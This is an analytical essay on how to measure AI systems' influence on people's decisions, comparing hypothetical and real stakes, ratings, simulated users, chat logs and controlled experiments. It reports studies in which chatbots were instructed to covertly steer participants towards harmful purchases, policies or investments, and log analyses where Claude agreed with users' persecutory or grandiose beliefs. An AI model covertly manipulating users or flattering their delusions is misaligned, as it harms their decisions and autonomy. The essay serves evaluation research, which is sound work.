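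Ceccato and colleagues (2018) ran a dictator game in which participants divided five euros between an envelope for themselves and one for another person. The money started either in their own envelope (the "give" version) or in the other person's (the "take" version). People gave about 9 percentage points more of the money when it was hypothetical, but the estimated effect of the "give" version, compared with the "take" version, on the amount given was about 10 points lower. Hypothetical money therefore biased the amount given upward and the estimated effect downward. If about half of the participants played each version, hypothetical money raised giving by roughly 14 points in the "take" version and by 4 or 5 in the "give" version.

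Fang and colleagues (2021) studied whether people bought a strawberry yogurt. Some chose in a virtual reality supermarket, while others chose from photos or nutritional labels. Making the choice hypothetical raised the share of decisions to buy by 18 points, but raised the estimated effect of virtual reality by only 5 points. Some of those 5 points could come from the difference between photos and labels, because only hypothetical buyers saw the photos.

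Enke and colleagues (2023) studied anchoring, the tendency for a number people have just seen to pull their estimates towards it. Participants first said whether a quantity, such as the population of Uzbekistan in millions, was above or below a number made from their birth year and phone number, and then estimated the quantity themselves. Their answers were about 6 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 100, when no money depended on accuracy.

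The estimates below come from the 2024 version of Fitzgerald's paper. The standard errors in brackets show how imprecise each estimate is. An estimate usually has to be about twice its standard error to count as statistically significant.

| Experiment | Intervention | Bias in levels | Bias in effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceccato and colleagues | "Give" instead of "take" | +9.3 points (2.6) | −9.5 points (5.2) |
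| Fang and colleagues | Virtual reality supermarket | +18.2 points (4.0) | +4.9 points (8.0) |
| Enke and colleagues | Anchor one point higher | +6.0 points (2.3) | +0.02 points (0.07) |

All three biases in levels are statistically significant, but none of the biases in effects is. The dictator game's bias in effects comes closest, with a 95% interval from about −20 to just above zero. That interval leaves open whether there was any bias in effects, but it rules out +9, the value expected if the bias in levels had carried over. The yogurt experiment is less informative. Its interval runs from about −11 to +21 points, and Fitzgerald notes that its biases in levels and effects are not significantly different.

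Much of the contrast in the anchoring result comes from the units, as Fitzgerald partly acknowledges. This contrast looks the most dramatic because the bias in effects is 99.7% smaller than the bias in levels. However, the bias in levels (6 points) is for switching from real to hypothetical stakes, whereas the bias in effects (0.02 points) is for moving the anchor by a single point. For an anchor 50 points higher, the bias in effects would be about 1 point, with an interval from about −6 to +8. Participants also always answered the hypothetical question first, so the apparent effect of the stakes could come from the order of the questions.

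Fitzgerald did not choose the three experiments systematically. He had planned a much larger reanalysis, but a pilot search turned up too few papers with public data. Two of the three came from that search, and he knew of the third because one of its authors had taught him. The experiments show that the biases can differ in practice, but not how often they do or by how much.

### Comparing separate studies

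A cheaper approach is to compare an intervention's effects across existing studies with and without real stakes. Li and colleagues (2021) did this for anchoring on the prices people would pay or accept. They found no significant difference and concluded that real stakes have no discernible impact on anchoring.

This rightly compares effects rather than averages, but according to Fitzgerald, nobody randomly assigned real stakes to these studies. Economists usually pay participants for their choices while psychologists often don't, and the two fields also recruit different students and follow different procedures. If real money weakens anchoring but economists use procedures that strengthen it, the two effects could cancel out and the stakes would seem not to matter.

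Larger collections of anchoring studies show how unreliable such comparisons can be. *50 Years of Anchoring*, a preprint covering 2,603 effects from research on all kinds of judgement, found evidence that anchoring was weaker when participants had incentives. The published version, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, reports the same from 2,601 effects. But incentives did not reduce anchoring in the same way in the preprint's own preregistered experiment with 1,968 people. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, which appears to describe the same experiment, lists incentives among the factors with small or null effects.

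This supports Fitzgerald's objection to comparing separate studies. It also gives some support to researchers who use hypothetical choices, because the experiment, which is the better evidence, suggests that the bias in effects is small for anchoring.

*Hypothetical nudges provide directional but noisy estimates of real behavior change* (2025) compared five field studies of nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented, with four styles of hypothetical scenario for each. Across the 20 hypothetical experiments, with 16,114 participants, the answers nearly always got the direction of the effect right, but the estimated sizes varied so widely that the researchers call them unreliable for cost-benefit analysis. In a poster on the same project, Gandhi (2023) adds that no style was consistently more accurate and that the scenarios consistently exaggerated how many people would act.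 The errors in the estimated effects had no such predictable direction.

The new participants in that project faced different stakes from the people in the original field studies, and they also answered at another time and outside the setting where the nudge had worked. Some of the error in the effects may come from the differences in time and setting, and separating their influence from that of the stakes would require a factorial experiment.

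### Whether real money reduces noise

Economists also pay participants because more careful choices should vary less, which would let an evaluator detect a smaller effect with the same number of people. Fitzgerald cites Smith and Walker's review of 31 studies, in which answers were almost always closer to the values theory predicted when the stakes were real. Other studies measured the overall spread of answers instead, and few reported how precise their comparisons were, so some of the differences they found may be due to chance.

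The overall spread of answers is a poor guide to the precision of the treatment effect, which is what an evaluator should care about. Fitzgerald demonstrates this with two small simulated datasets. In the dataset representing hypothetical choices, the standard deviation of the answers is higher than in the other (0.592 versus 0.401), but the standard error of the treatment effect is lower (0.135 versus 0.173). The intervention's large effect in that dataset pushes the two groups apart, which widens the overall spread without increasing the variation within each group. Variation within groups is what makes an effect hard to measure.

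Hypothetical answers can also be less scattered yet show a smaller effect. Suppose that inattentive people in a hypothetical dictator game all choose an equal split, whatever the experimenter tells them. Their answers are less scattered, but the intervention affects only the attentive people, so its average effect shrinks and its standard error may grow. This possibility matters for donation experiments because hypothetical choices were less scattered than real ones in the £1 game run by Brañas-Garza and colleagues.

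In the yogurt experiment, hypothetical stakes significantly reduced both the spread of answers and the standard error of the treatment effect, the opposite of what economists usually expect. This is probably because answers can't differ much when nearly everyone says they would buy, not because people took more care. In the other two experiments, hypothetical stakes slightly increased both measures, but not significantly.

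Higher stakes do not always make choices more consistent with theory either. In *How Real is Hypothetical?*, Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues (2024) tested the Allais paradox, a set of gambles in which many people's choices break the standard economic rules for weighing risks. Raising the stakes increased these departures. Researchers may still have good reasons to pay participants real money, but they can't rely on it to reduce noise.

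### How strong the argument is

A test that includes no intervention cannot show how hypothetical stakes change an intervention's effect. Fitzgerald also proves that the two biases differ unless β₃ is exactly β₂ / (1 − E[D]), which he observes almost never happens. He is right, but the difference could be as small as that between 9.3 and 9.4 points. Whether evaluators should worry depends on how large β₃ usually is, which the algebra cannot determine.

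Nobody has shown that hypothetical designs generally bias effects. Few factorial experiments exist, and their estimates of β₃ are noisy because each is a difference between two differences. In the dictator game and yogurt experiments, the standard error of the bias in effects is twice that of the bias in levels, so estimating it as precisely would take about four times as many participants. Fitzgerald suspects that researchers often leave insignificant interactions out of their papers. If so, the published cases may overstate how often the stakes change an effect.

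In some cases, an intervention does clearly seem to affect people's answers differently from their behavior. Fitzgerald cites a study by Campos-Mercade and colleagues (2024) of a donation-based incentive for vaccination. People's stated preferences correlated strongly with whether they were vaccinated, as one would want from a surrogate outcome. Yet the incentive significantly reduced stated preferences for vaccination while significantly increasing actual vaccination. An evaluator who had only the stated preferences would have advised against an incentive that increased vaccination.

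Fitzgerald describes another case in *Money Talks*, an undated poster proposing a new experiment. Holt and Laury (2005) studied whether people become more cautious as the sums in a gamble grow. Average choices did not differ significantly between real and hypothetical gambles, but the effect of larger sums differed enough to change the conclusion. Raising the sums is a fairly unusual intervention, because a larger payoff means little to someone who will not receive it.

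The poster also offers a theory of when the bias should appear. Hypothetical stakes should shrink the effect of anything that changes what participants stand to gain or lose, such as a higher payoff or a greater risk of an audit, and enlarge the effect of things unrelated to the payoff, such as reading the question in a foreign language. Psychologists think a foreign language makes people deliberate more, which real money may already do. Fitzgerald notes that foreign language effects on risk-taking are 53.3% smaller in experiments with real incentives, but this figure comes from comparing separate studies, so it has the same weakness as the comparison by Li and colleagues.

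If the theory applied to chatbots, a test with hypothetical donations would underrate a chatbot that talked about what a donation would cost the donor and overrate one that relied on a friendly tone. The poster has no results yet, so this is only a guess.

The same problem affects comparisons between kinds of people. Herziger and Hoelzl (2017), in *Underestimated Habits*, found that hypothetical choices of meals and groceries understated how much habits influence people's choices. The study did not assign habits at random, so this is not a treatment effect. But an evaluator who relies on hypothetical choices to find which users a chatbot influences most could make a similar mistake, even if their estimate of the average effect is right.

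Fitzgerald concludes that researchers should presume the stakes matter and use real ones, at least for a randomly chosen share of participants or decisions. The evidence supports a slightly weaker position. Hypothetical choices often show whether an intervention raises or lowers an outcome, but the vaccination study shows that they don't always, and the nudge experiments give little reason to trust the size of the effect. Both limits apply even when real and hypothetical choices match on average.

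### Stakes in studies of AI influence

No study of AI influence appears to have randomly assigned people to real or hypothetical stakes, though the field is growing quickly and one may exist. The Save the Children experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues used real money in every group, so it estimated α and β₁ but not β₂ or β₃. Adding groups who only imagined having a £1 bonus would have shown whether the AI's effect of 21 pence is larger or smaller when donations are hypothetical.

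The closest research varies how much money is at stake when people take advice from an AI. In *Raising the Stakes* (2024), online workers judged whether reviews were fake, with advice from an AI. The researchers increased the pressure on some workers by playing on their fear of losing potential earnings. Workers under more pressure used the advice more appropriately, whether or not the AI explained it. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) compares ways of paying people who work with AI. Dynamic incentives reduced overreliance on the AI's advice, while static ones encouraged people to game the reward.

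A trial at Clemson University comes closer to the four-group design. *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives*, registered to run from August to October 2026, assigns people to one of three penalties for wrong answers in an object-counting task. Everyone does the task with and without an AI's recommendation, so the researchers can estimate how the size of the penalty changes the effect of the advice.

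These studies make it more plausible that stakes sometimes alter an AI's effect, but none of them compares real money with imaginary money. They also use tasks with a correct answer, where higher stakes give people a reason to check the advice. A donation has no correct answer to check, so the results may not carry over to persuasion. The sum also matters, because if people treat £1 much like imaginary money, a test using £1 could find no bias in effects even though one would appear at £50.

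## Evidence from ratings, self-reports and simulated users

Most evaluations of AI influence do not involve a human choice, real or hypothetical. In *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, Anna Gausen of the UK's AI Security Institute says the most common methods are refusal benchmarks and simulated users. Both run automatically, so developers can repeat them on every new model, whereas testing each model on thousands of volunteers would be slow and expensive.

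The table lists six easy-to-collect measures and the assumption an evaluator of a charity chatbot must make to use each one to predict donations.

| Measure | What it scores | Assumption needed to predict donations |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal benchmark | How often the model refuses requests to manipulate someone | Models that refuse less also raise donations more |
| Model as judge | Another AI model's opinion of how persuasive a conversation is | The judge ranks conversations in the same order as their effects on donors |
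| Simulated user | How far a model playing a donor changes its answers | Real donors would change by about as much |
| Raters comparing messages | Which appeal people find more persuasive | The appeal they pick also raises more money |
| Users' own ratings | How much people liked or trusted the chatbot | People give more after conversations they like |
| Chat logs | Signs of influence in ordinary conversations | The user went on to donate, and would not have done so anyway |

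Refusal benchmarks rest on the weakest assumption, that how often a model refuses harmful requests indicates how much it harms people's decisions. A model might agree to write a letter pressuring someone's grandmother to hand over her savings, but write it so clumsily that she throws it away. Another model might refuse every such request and still talk a user into a bad purchase while answering an ordinary question.

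A model that judges persuasiveness at least scores the conversation itself, and it can apply the same instructions to thousands of conversations. But it can only assess how persuasive the text looks. Gausen points out that an argument's effect depends on who the user is, what they already thought and where they meet it, and that influence can build up over repeated conversations. A judge model that reads one transcript has little of this information. Counting suspicious techniques has the same weakness. Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative techniques did not reliably predict how successful it was.

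### How well ratings predict persuasion

People who design health campaigns have relied on ratings for decades. They show draft messages to members of the target audience, ask which is most convincing, and use the winner. The communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe reviewed 151 pairs of messages that had both ratings and a measure of actual persuasion. The higher-rated message was more effective in 58% of pairs, which was not a statistically significant difference from the 50% expected by chance.

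This poor record doesn't prove that ratings are useless. With 151 pairs, 58% is close to statistically significant. The measured effects are also noisy. If two messages work about equally well, which one comes out ahead in a particular study is a matter of chance, and no rater could predict it.

Researchers who defend ratings usually cite correlations. In *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007) combined 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41 between ratings and attitudes, after correcting for measurement error. They concluded that ratings are valuable for developing campaigns. Noar and colleagues later combined six studies that followed people who had seen anti-smoking messages. Ratings correlated at 0.26 with intentions to quit and 0.20 with quitting behavior.

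These correlations compare people, but a campaign designer compares messages and needs the message with the higher average rating to have the larger average effect. Comparing people and comparing messages can give opposite results, as in this invented example where three people read each of two charity appeals.

| | Ratings out of 7 | Donations | Average rating | Average donation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
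| Appeal A | 3, 5, 7 | 10p, 30p, 50p | 5 | 30p |
| Appeal B | 2, 4, 6 | 20p, 40p, 60p | 4 | 40p |

Within each appeal, people who gave higher ratings also gave more money, perhaps because generous people like charity appeals in general. Across all six people, the correlation between ratings and donations is 0.83, far higher than any in the meta-analyses. Yet a charity that chose the appeal with the higher rating would choose A and raise less money.

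Caffier and colleagues found a weak correlation between ratings of charity appeals and donations, but it also mixes differences between people with differences between appeals. Their comparison of AI and human writers is more relevant. Ratings and donations both favored the AI, but they would agree on a single comparison half the time by chance.

Attitudes and intentions seem much better than ratings for choosing between messages. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (2021), also by O'Keefe, drew on 317 studies of 22 ways of varying a message. The relative effectiveness of the messages was very similar whether the studies measured attitudes, intentions or behavior. The likely reason is that people who rate a message are guessing how persuasive it is, whereas a randomized study of attitudes measures how reading the message affected people.

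This is the best evidence that an attitude outcome can serve as a surrogate, at least for ranking messages. An evaluator can't use it to predict how much behavior will change, because one message can beat another on every measure while neither changes behavior much. Stated preferences can also indicate the wrong direction of effect, as they did in the vaccination study by Campos-Mercade and colleagues, although that study tested a donation incentive rather than a message.

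### Simulated participants

A more ambitious way to save money is to replace the human participants with a language model. An evaluator gives the model a description of a person, has it talk to the chatbot in that role, and gives it the questionnaire that a human participant would fill in. Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, checked this approach against real people. They recruited 1,200 American adults and created 1,200 simulated participants matched to their traits, plus another 1,200 from invented profiles. These groups add up to 3,600, but the paper's abstract gives the total as 3,200.

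Real and simulated participants all read or discussed arguments about climate change and plastic waste. A third read a fixed written statement, a third talked to a standard chatbot, and a third talked to a chatbot that first asked about their lives. Each version used one of four strategies, such as asking people to picture their future selves or appealing to their sense of right and wrong. The conversations lasted at most five rounds.

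The table gives some of the average changes from before to after, converted to points out of 100.

| Outcome | Real people | Simulated from real people | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for climate policies | +1.4 | +5.0 | +10.1 |
| Intention to act | +0.7 | +10.7 | +18.7 |
| Attitude to sustainable consumption | +1.7 | +13.9 | +24.6 |
| Own use of single-use plastic | +0.1 | −20.9 | −16.6 |

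The last row measures how much plastic people had already used, which a short conversation cannot change. Real participants gave almost exactly the same answer afterwards, but the language models changed theirs by about 20 points. Doudkin and colleagues suggest that the models may be biased towards socially desirable answers. If so, a simulated user may agree with a chatbot because agreeing is polite, regardless of how good the argument is.

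There is little sign that the simulations ranked the strategies correctly, which could have made them useful to an evaluator despite their exaggerated effects. For reported plastic use, the changes among synthetic and real participants had a correlation of −0.97 across the four strategies, so the strategies that changed one group's reports most changed the other's least. This reversal may be mostly noise, because there were only four strategies and the real participants hardly changed at all. Still, the result provides no evidence that simulations can identify the most effective strategy.

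The researchers had chosen their four strategies by testing seven on synthetic participants, in 15,000 simulated conversations, and keeping those that performed best. If synthetic participants respond to different things than people do, one of the three discarded strategies might have worked better on the real participants.

Doudkin and colleagues did find two significant effects of the chatbots on real people. Picturing a future self with the personalized chatbot slightly raised intentions to act, and the standard chatbot slightly improved attitudes to sustainable consumption. The study tested so many outcomes and strategies that two such results could easily arise by chance. The comparison group also read a statement with the same aim, so the near-zero effects mean that chatting added little to reading.

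Even the human results did not measure behavior directly, because participants reported their beliefs, habits and intentions, and chose between products that they did not have to buy. The experiment therefore shows that simulated answers differ from human answers, and there is a further gap between human answers and human behavior. The paper dates from March 2025. Newer models may imitate people better, but developers would need new data from real people to find out.

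### The advisers people prefer and the advice they follow

Evaluators also ask people directly whether they trust AI or would take its advice. Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes, psychologists at City St George's, University of London, compared such answers with decisions about real money. The Russian news report *Ненавидите нейросети?* ("Do you hate neural networks?") (Antipov, 2026) describes their three experiments with more than 1,250 people.

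Participants first said whether they would prefer financial advice from a human or an AI, and most chose the human. They then looked at an investment and decided how much to put in. Next they received a recommendation from a human or an AI, chosen at random, and could change the amount. They stood to win or lose real money.

Psychologists measure the influence of a recommendation by its weight of advice:

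Weight of advice = (final amount − first amount) / (recommended amount − first amount)

If someone plans to invest £100, hears a recommendation of £200 and ends up investing £143, they have moved 43% of the way towards the recommendation, so the weight is 0.43. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and a weight of 1 means following it completely.

*AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, a 2023 conference poster by Musso and Kappes, reports an average of 0.43. It covers two experiments, probably the first two of the three, with 138 and 578 people. Participants made 32 investments in one experiment and 26 in the other, and they gave AI and human advice about the same weight.

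Most people preferred a human, but the average preference was weak. In the first experiment, it was about 57 on a scale where 0 meant a strong preference for an AI, 50 meant indifference and 100 meant a strong preference for a human. *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso, 2024) reports that, in the same two experiments, participants with strong preferences made more use of advice from the source they preferred. So the average participant, who was nearly indifferent, treated the two sources alike, but people who strongly disliked AI advice discounted it somewhat.

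In one of the three experiments, according to Antipov, people who trusted AI less were more likely to choose a human adviser, but they were no less responsive when the advice came from an AI. The researchers think people can dislike the technology for reasons that have little to do with whether a particular recommendation seems useful. An evaluator who took these participants' low trust as evidence of low influence would have been wrong.

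In the poster, people's intention to take advice from each source predicted their behavior better than their preference between the two sources did. Intentions were also a fairly good guide to behavior in the results on persuasive messages. Asking about the behavior itself seems more useful than asking about general feelings towards AI.

The experiments compared two sources of advice with each other, but not with having no advice. Each person's first decision served as the baseline, but people given a second chance to decide might have changed their minds anyway. If the recommendations were sensible, some of those changes would have been towards them and would look like influence. The researchers also did not study whether the advice was good, so following it was not necessarily a mistake.

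*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports an experiment on how good and bad advice affected people's choice between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by over 20 percentage points. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, that share fell by almost 30 points. Human advisers with a financial incentive to persuade also influenced people's choices, but significantly less. The University of Bayreuth (2026) reports that telling some participants the chatbot belonged to a bank that could profit from their choice did not measurably reduce its influence.

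*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) reports a field experiment in which a savings bank's customers were more likely to follow AI investment advice when a human adviser was involved, largely because the human made the advice more emotionally appealing. AI advice was about as influential as human advice in one set of experiments, more influential than human advice in another, and more influential with a human's help in a third. The tasks and advisers differed too much for a general ranking, and a survey question about trust in AI could not have predicted all three results.

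Part of the difficulty is that someone who assesses advice is in a different position from someone who has to act on it. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes a meta-analysis that separates the two to explain why some studies find a strong preference for human advice and others find none. Hired raters and judge models always assess advice without having to act on it.

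### What chat logs can show

Chat logs have one advantage over all the evidence above because they come from people using AI for their own reasons. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a method designed to protect users' privacy to analyze 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations for "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation could undermine a person's ability to judge and act for themselves.

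Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, or fewer than about 1,500 in the whole sample. The rate was substantially higher for personal topics such as relationships and lifestyle, and it rose over time. Even a rate of one in a thousand would mean 10,000 severe cases a day on a service with ten million daily conversations.

Claude sometimes agreed emphatically with users who believed that others were persecuting them or who had grandiose ideas about who they were. It made definite moral judgments about people after hearing only one side. It also wrote complete personal messages on sensitive matters, which users appeared to send word for word.

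That last pattern is the closest the study comes to observing a decision, but the logs don't show whether Claude changed it. Suppose someone describes an argument with their partner, and Claude concludes that the partner is manipulative and drafts a message ending the relationship. The user later says they sent it. We know that the user sent Claude's words, but not whether they would have ended the relationship that week without Claude. People who ask for help with such a message are often close to ending things already.

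Users who never asked for such help would therefore be a poor comparison group. The rise over time may also have several causes; for example, the model may have changed, or people may have started bringing it more personal problems. The scores describe the potential for harm in a conversation. Using them to estimate an effect on decisions would require a comparison group of similar people who had the same problem but used a different assistant or none.

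Users gave higher approval ratings to the conversations with more disempowerment potential. Sharma and colleagues suggest that what people like in the short term may conflict with what keeps them in control of their lives. This finding is a serious problem for anyone who uses approval to judge whether a conversation went well. It is weaker evidence about influence, because people may approve of a chatbot because it agrees with them and so leaves their minds unchanged.

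Ratings and behavior can move in opposite directions. Gausen describes a study in which 3,500 people used AI systems for a month. Researchers varied how strongly each system encouraged users to treat it as a companion. Over time, people sought more AI companionship while enjoying it less. An evaluator who tracked only enjoyment would have concluded that people were becoming less drawn to the systems.

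Logs are much more informative when researchers can connect them to what people did. In *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, Baldinger (2026) studied an American wealth management platform that introduced an AI assistant in November 2024. The data link investors' conversations with the assistant to their trades and holdings. Investors started using the assistant at different times, so Baldinger could compare how a person's portfolio changed after they started with how the portfolios of people who weren't using it changed over the same period, a method called difference-in-differences.

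Adopting the assistant increased investment in index funds, relative to individual stocks, by 7.6 percentage points. It also reduced the expected return that investors lost by diversifying too little. This reduction was equivalent to 0.43 percentage points a year on average, which would be easy to overlook on a small account, and 1.01 points for those with the least diversified portfolios.

These are real decisions in an everyday setting, but investors were not randomly assigned to use the assistant. The method controls for fixed differences between investors, such as wealth or caution, and for market movements that affect everyone, but not for a change in an investor's intentions that coincides with adoption. For example, someone who has just decided to stop picking stocks may open the assistant to ask how, and their switch to index funds would then look like an effect of the assistant.

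### The case for cheap measures

The strongest reason to keep using ratings and automated tests is that some questions are about what the model does. Suppose a company forbids its chatbot from trying to make users feel guilty for leaving. A judge model can check whether the chatbot follows this rule by counting guilt-inducing replies in transcripts, without assuming anything about how users respond. An attempt can matter even if it fails, just as a bank would want to know about an employee who tried to defraud customers and failed.

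Automated tests are also repeatable. A developer can give two versions of a model the same thousand requests and see whether the newer one complies more often. With human participants, the second experiment would involve different people and might take place when the topic was in the news. Detecting a small difference between versions could also take thousands of participants.

Simulated users also make it safer to test how a model treats vulnerable people. A simulated user can play someone who is delusional, or who is thinking of giving up essential medicine, while the evaluator checks whether the model encourages them. It would be irresponsible to run that test by trying to persuade a real patient. The simulation gives direct evidence of how the model responds, but poor evidence of what a real patient would do.

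A model's outputs can still change people's decisions when a test finds no manipulation in them. In the investment experiments, people changed what they did with their money after an ordinary recommendation, which such a test would probably not have flagged.

Ratings, self-reports and simulated users can also help evaluators decide what to test on people. For example, the higher rates in conversations about relationships are a good reason to run experiments there first. Evaluators can use ratings to narrow a hundred chatbot scripts down to five, provided that they also test a few randomly chosen rejected scripts. If the rejected scripts change as many decisions as the top five, the ratings did not help identify the more influential scripts.

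## Experiments in which the stakes are invented

Testing whether a chatbot can talk people into a bad purchase could leave some participants with one. Researchers usually avoid this by inventing the stakes. Participants may know that the situation is imaginary, believe that they are giving up money when they aren't, or do an hour of real work for a client that doesn't exist.

### Imagined purchases and quarrels

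*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has the most openly imaginary of these designs. Its 233 participants played the part of someone asking an AI assistant for advice. Some chose a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and an online clothes shop. Others decided how to cope with low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work. Each scenario came with a ready-made request and four options, only one of which suited the request. In the shopping scenarios, the three harmful options were a cheap product that did not exist, one that was over budget, and one with a low price but a subscription that made it more expensive in the long run. In the emotional scenarios, they were withdrawing, venting and self-blame.

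Participants rated every option on a ten-point scale, chatted with an assistant for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again. They were randomly assigned to one of three versions of the assistant, all of which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and had the participant's scores from a personality questionnaire. The neutral version was meant to help. The manipulative version had a hidden goal of steering the participant towards one particular harmful option, and its instructions set a reward of 100 points for that option, 50 for another harmful one and none for the best one. The third version had the same hidden goal and a list of manipulation tactics from psychology.

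| Assistant | Financial: switched to a harmful option | Financial: switched to the best option | Emotional: switched to a harmful option | Emotional: switched to the best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Manipulative | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Manipulative, with tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

These figures come from the paper's results section, where the gap between the manipulative and neutral assistants is 33 points. In the abstract, the rates of harmful financial switches are 62.3% with the manipulative assistant and 35.8% with the neutral one, a gap of about 27 points. Both gaps are large, but neither is precise, because each group had only about 39 people, who made three judgments each.

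The neutral assistant gave good advice, and about three in ten judgments moved to the best option. The 33-point gap is therefore between a harmful adviser and a helpful one. It would probably have been smaller if the comparison group had thought again without an assistant.

The list of tactics barely changed how often people switched, but it may have made the assistant's manipulation easier to spot. In the financial scenarios, 29% of people given the version with tactics mentioned signs of a hidden motive in their feedback, compared with 13% for the plain manipulative version and none for the neutral one. Most participants still found the manipulative assistants helpful.

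Sabour and colleagues measured hypothetical choices. The budget belonged to an invented shopper, so participants who came to prefer the expensive fitness tracker weren't overspending their own money. Someone with their own $100 to spend might resist harder, or might look up the product that nobody had reviewed. The emotional scenarios could instead understate the effect. A person who has just quarrelled with a friend may be easier to push towards self-blame than a calm participant reading about a quarrel, and the researchers had also screened out people with mental or physical health conditions. The experiment shows that a chatbot with a simple hidden goal can change which option people say they prefer, but it is still unknown how many of them would have paid for the subscription.

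### Charities, funds and supplements that did not exist

The Google DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues made the money feel real to participants. It recruited 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India through online work platforms, and tested Gemini 3 Pro in public policy, finance and health. Participants marked their view on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after learning more about the topic, then faced two decisions.

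The study randomly assigned about a third of participants to each of three groups. The control group turned over information cards. The second group chatted with Gemini for at least five exchanges while it pursued a covert goal, such as getting the participant to oppose a policy. Gemini was instructed not to invent misinformation or deceive. In the third group, Gemini also had a covert goal, but it was instructed to use specific manipulative techniques, such as appeals to guilt. The researchers call the second group's condition non-explicit steering and the third's explicit steering.

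In the policy experiments, participants considered proposals such as letting the police use live facial recognition. They believed that local non-profits were partners in the study. They could say they wanted to sign an anonymous petition, and could then donate some or all of their bonus to a non-profit, in steps of 10%. The researchers did not let participants leave the browser window, because a quick search would have shown that the non-profits were made up.

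In the finance experiments, participants thought they were testing an investment platform. They divided an imaginary $1,000 between a stable fund and a risky one, both invented. They could then ask to consult a professional adviser, and they could stake an extra $1 on the mix they had chosen. A replay of past markets would supposedly double the dollar, return it or halve it, but no replay took place. The health experiments offered two fictitious supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation, usually a stronger one with more side effects and a gentler one. Participants could ask to consult a health adviser, and they could give up some or all of their bonus for a trial supply, from three days for 20% to seven days for the whole bonus.

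Each domain therefore had one measure of agreement in principle and one of a choice that appeared to cost participants money. Participants believed the choices involving money were real. The same is true of the agreement measures to the extent that participants expected a petition or an adviser to follow.

The researchers counted a belief as strengthened if it moved at least halfway from its starting point to the end of the scale on the same side. They counted it as flipped if it crossed the midpoint to the side that the chatbot or cards promoted. Only beliefs that started on the opposite side could count as flipped, and only the rest could count as strengthened. The percentages below follow from the counts in the paper's appendix.

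| Outcome | Cards | Covert goal only | Told to manipulate | Odds ratio, told to manipulate against cards (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% | 1.46 (1.17–1.81) |
| Policy: belief flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% | 2.10 (1.64–2.69) |
| Policy: would sign petition | 34% | 39% | 40% | 1.34 (1.13–1.58) |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% | 1.25 (0.99–1.58) |
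| Finance: belief strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% | 4.76 (3.65–6.21) |
| Finance: belief flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% | 3.44 (2.63–4.51) |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% | 1.20 (0.96–1.49) |
| Finance: invested the extra bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% | 1.52 (1.28–1.81) |
| Health: belief strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% | 1.04 (0.82–1.32) |
| Health: belief flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% | 1.42 (1.11–1.82) |
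| Health: asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% | 1.07 (0.87–1.32) |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% | 1.16 (0.87–1.53) |

In public policy, the chatbot changed beliefs and willingness to sign, but had no statistically significant effect on donations. In finance, it changed beliefs and investment but not requests for an adviser. In health, it changed only beliefs, and not always in the intended direction. The version without manipulation instructions strengthened fewer beliefs about supplements than the cards did.

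The odds ratio for investing the bonus shows how the last column works. In the group whose chatbot was instructed to manipulate, 713 people invested and 431 did not. In the card group, 531 invested and 489 did not.

Odds with the chatbot = 713 / 431 = 1.65

Odds with the cards = 531 / 489 = 1.09

Odds ratio = 1.65 / 1.09 = 1.52

The interval comes from the same four counts. The standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm is √(1/713 + 1/431 + 1/531 + 1/489), or about 0.087. Moving 1.96 standard errors to either side of the logarithm of 1.52 and converting back gives an interval of 1.28 to 1.81. The chatbot raised investment from 52% to 62%.

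### What the invented decisions measured

The policy results are consistent with the chatbots increasing donations as well as changing opinions and petition signing. The odds ratio for donations was 1.25 with either chatbot, the same as the ratio for petitions with the covert goal alone. The petition result was significant and the donation results were not, largely because few people donated, which made the estimates less precise. Combining the two chatbot groups gives 349 donors out of 2,385 people, against 147 out of 1,218 with the cards. The odds ratio is still 1.25, and its interval narrows to about 1.02 to 1.54, which just excludes no effect. Nobody planned that comparison in advance, so it is weak evidence of an increase, but it is a good reason not to conclude that the chatbots had no effect on donations.

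The petition measure is also not fully independent of belief. Akbulut and colleagues define success as signing a petition that agrees with the chatbot's goal, but participants saw only the petition that matched their final opinion, so only those who ended up on the chatbot's side could count as successes. Some of the extra signatures may therefore follow automatically from the extra changes of mind.

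The payout rules weaken the investment result in a different way. The British and American descriptions of the stable fund mentioned a gain of about 8% in a good year and a loss of about 2% in a bad one. The replay would double the extra dollar if the chosen mix gained more than 5%, and return it whole if the mix moved by less than 5% in either direction. Anyone who had put everything in the stable fund could therefore expect to double the dollar or get it back. Keeping the dollar made sense mainly for people who hadn't worked this out or didn't trust the platform.

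A chatbot that helped people understand the funds could have raised investment without manipulating anyone, and the researchers suggest that conversation may have led people to engage more deeply with the technical details. The dollar also went into whatever mix the participant had chosen, so a person could reject the chatbot's advice and still invest.

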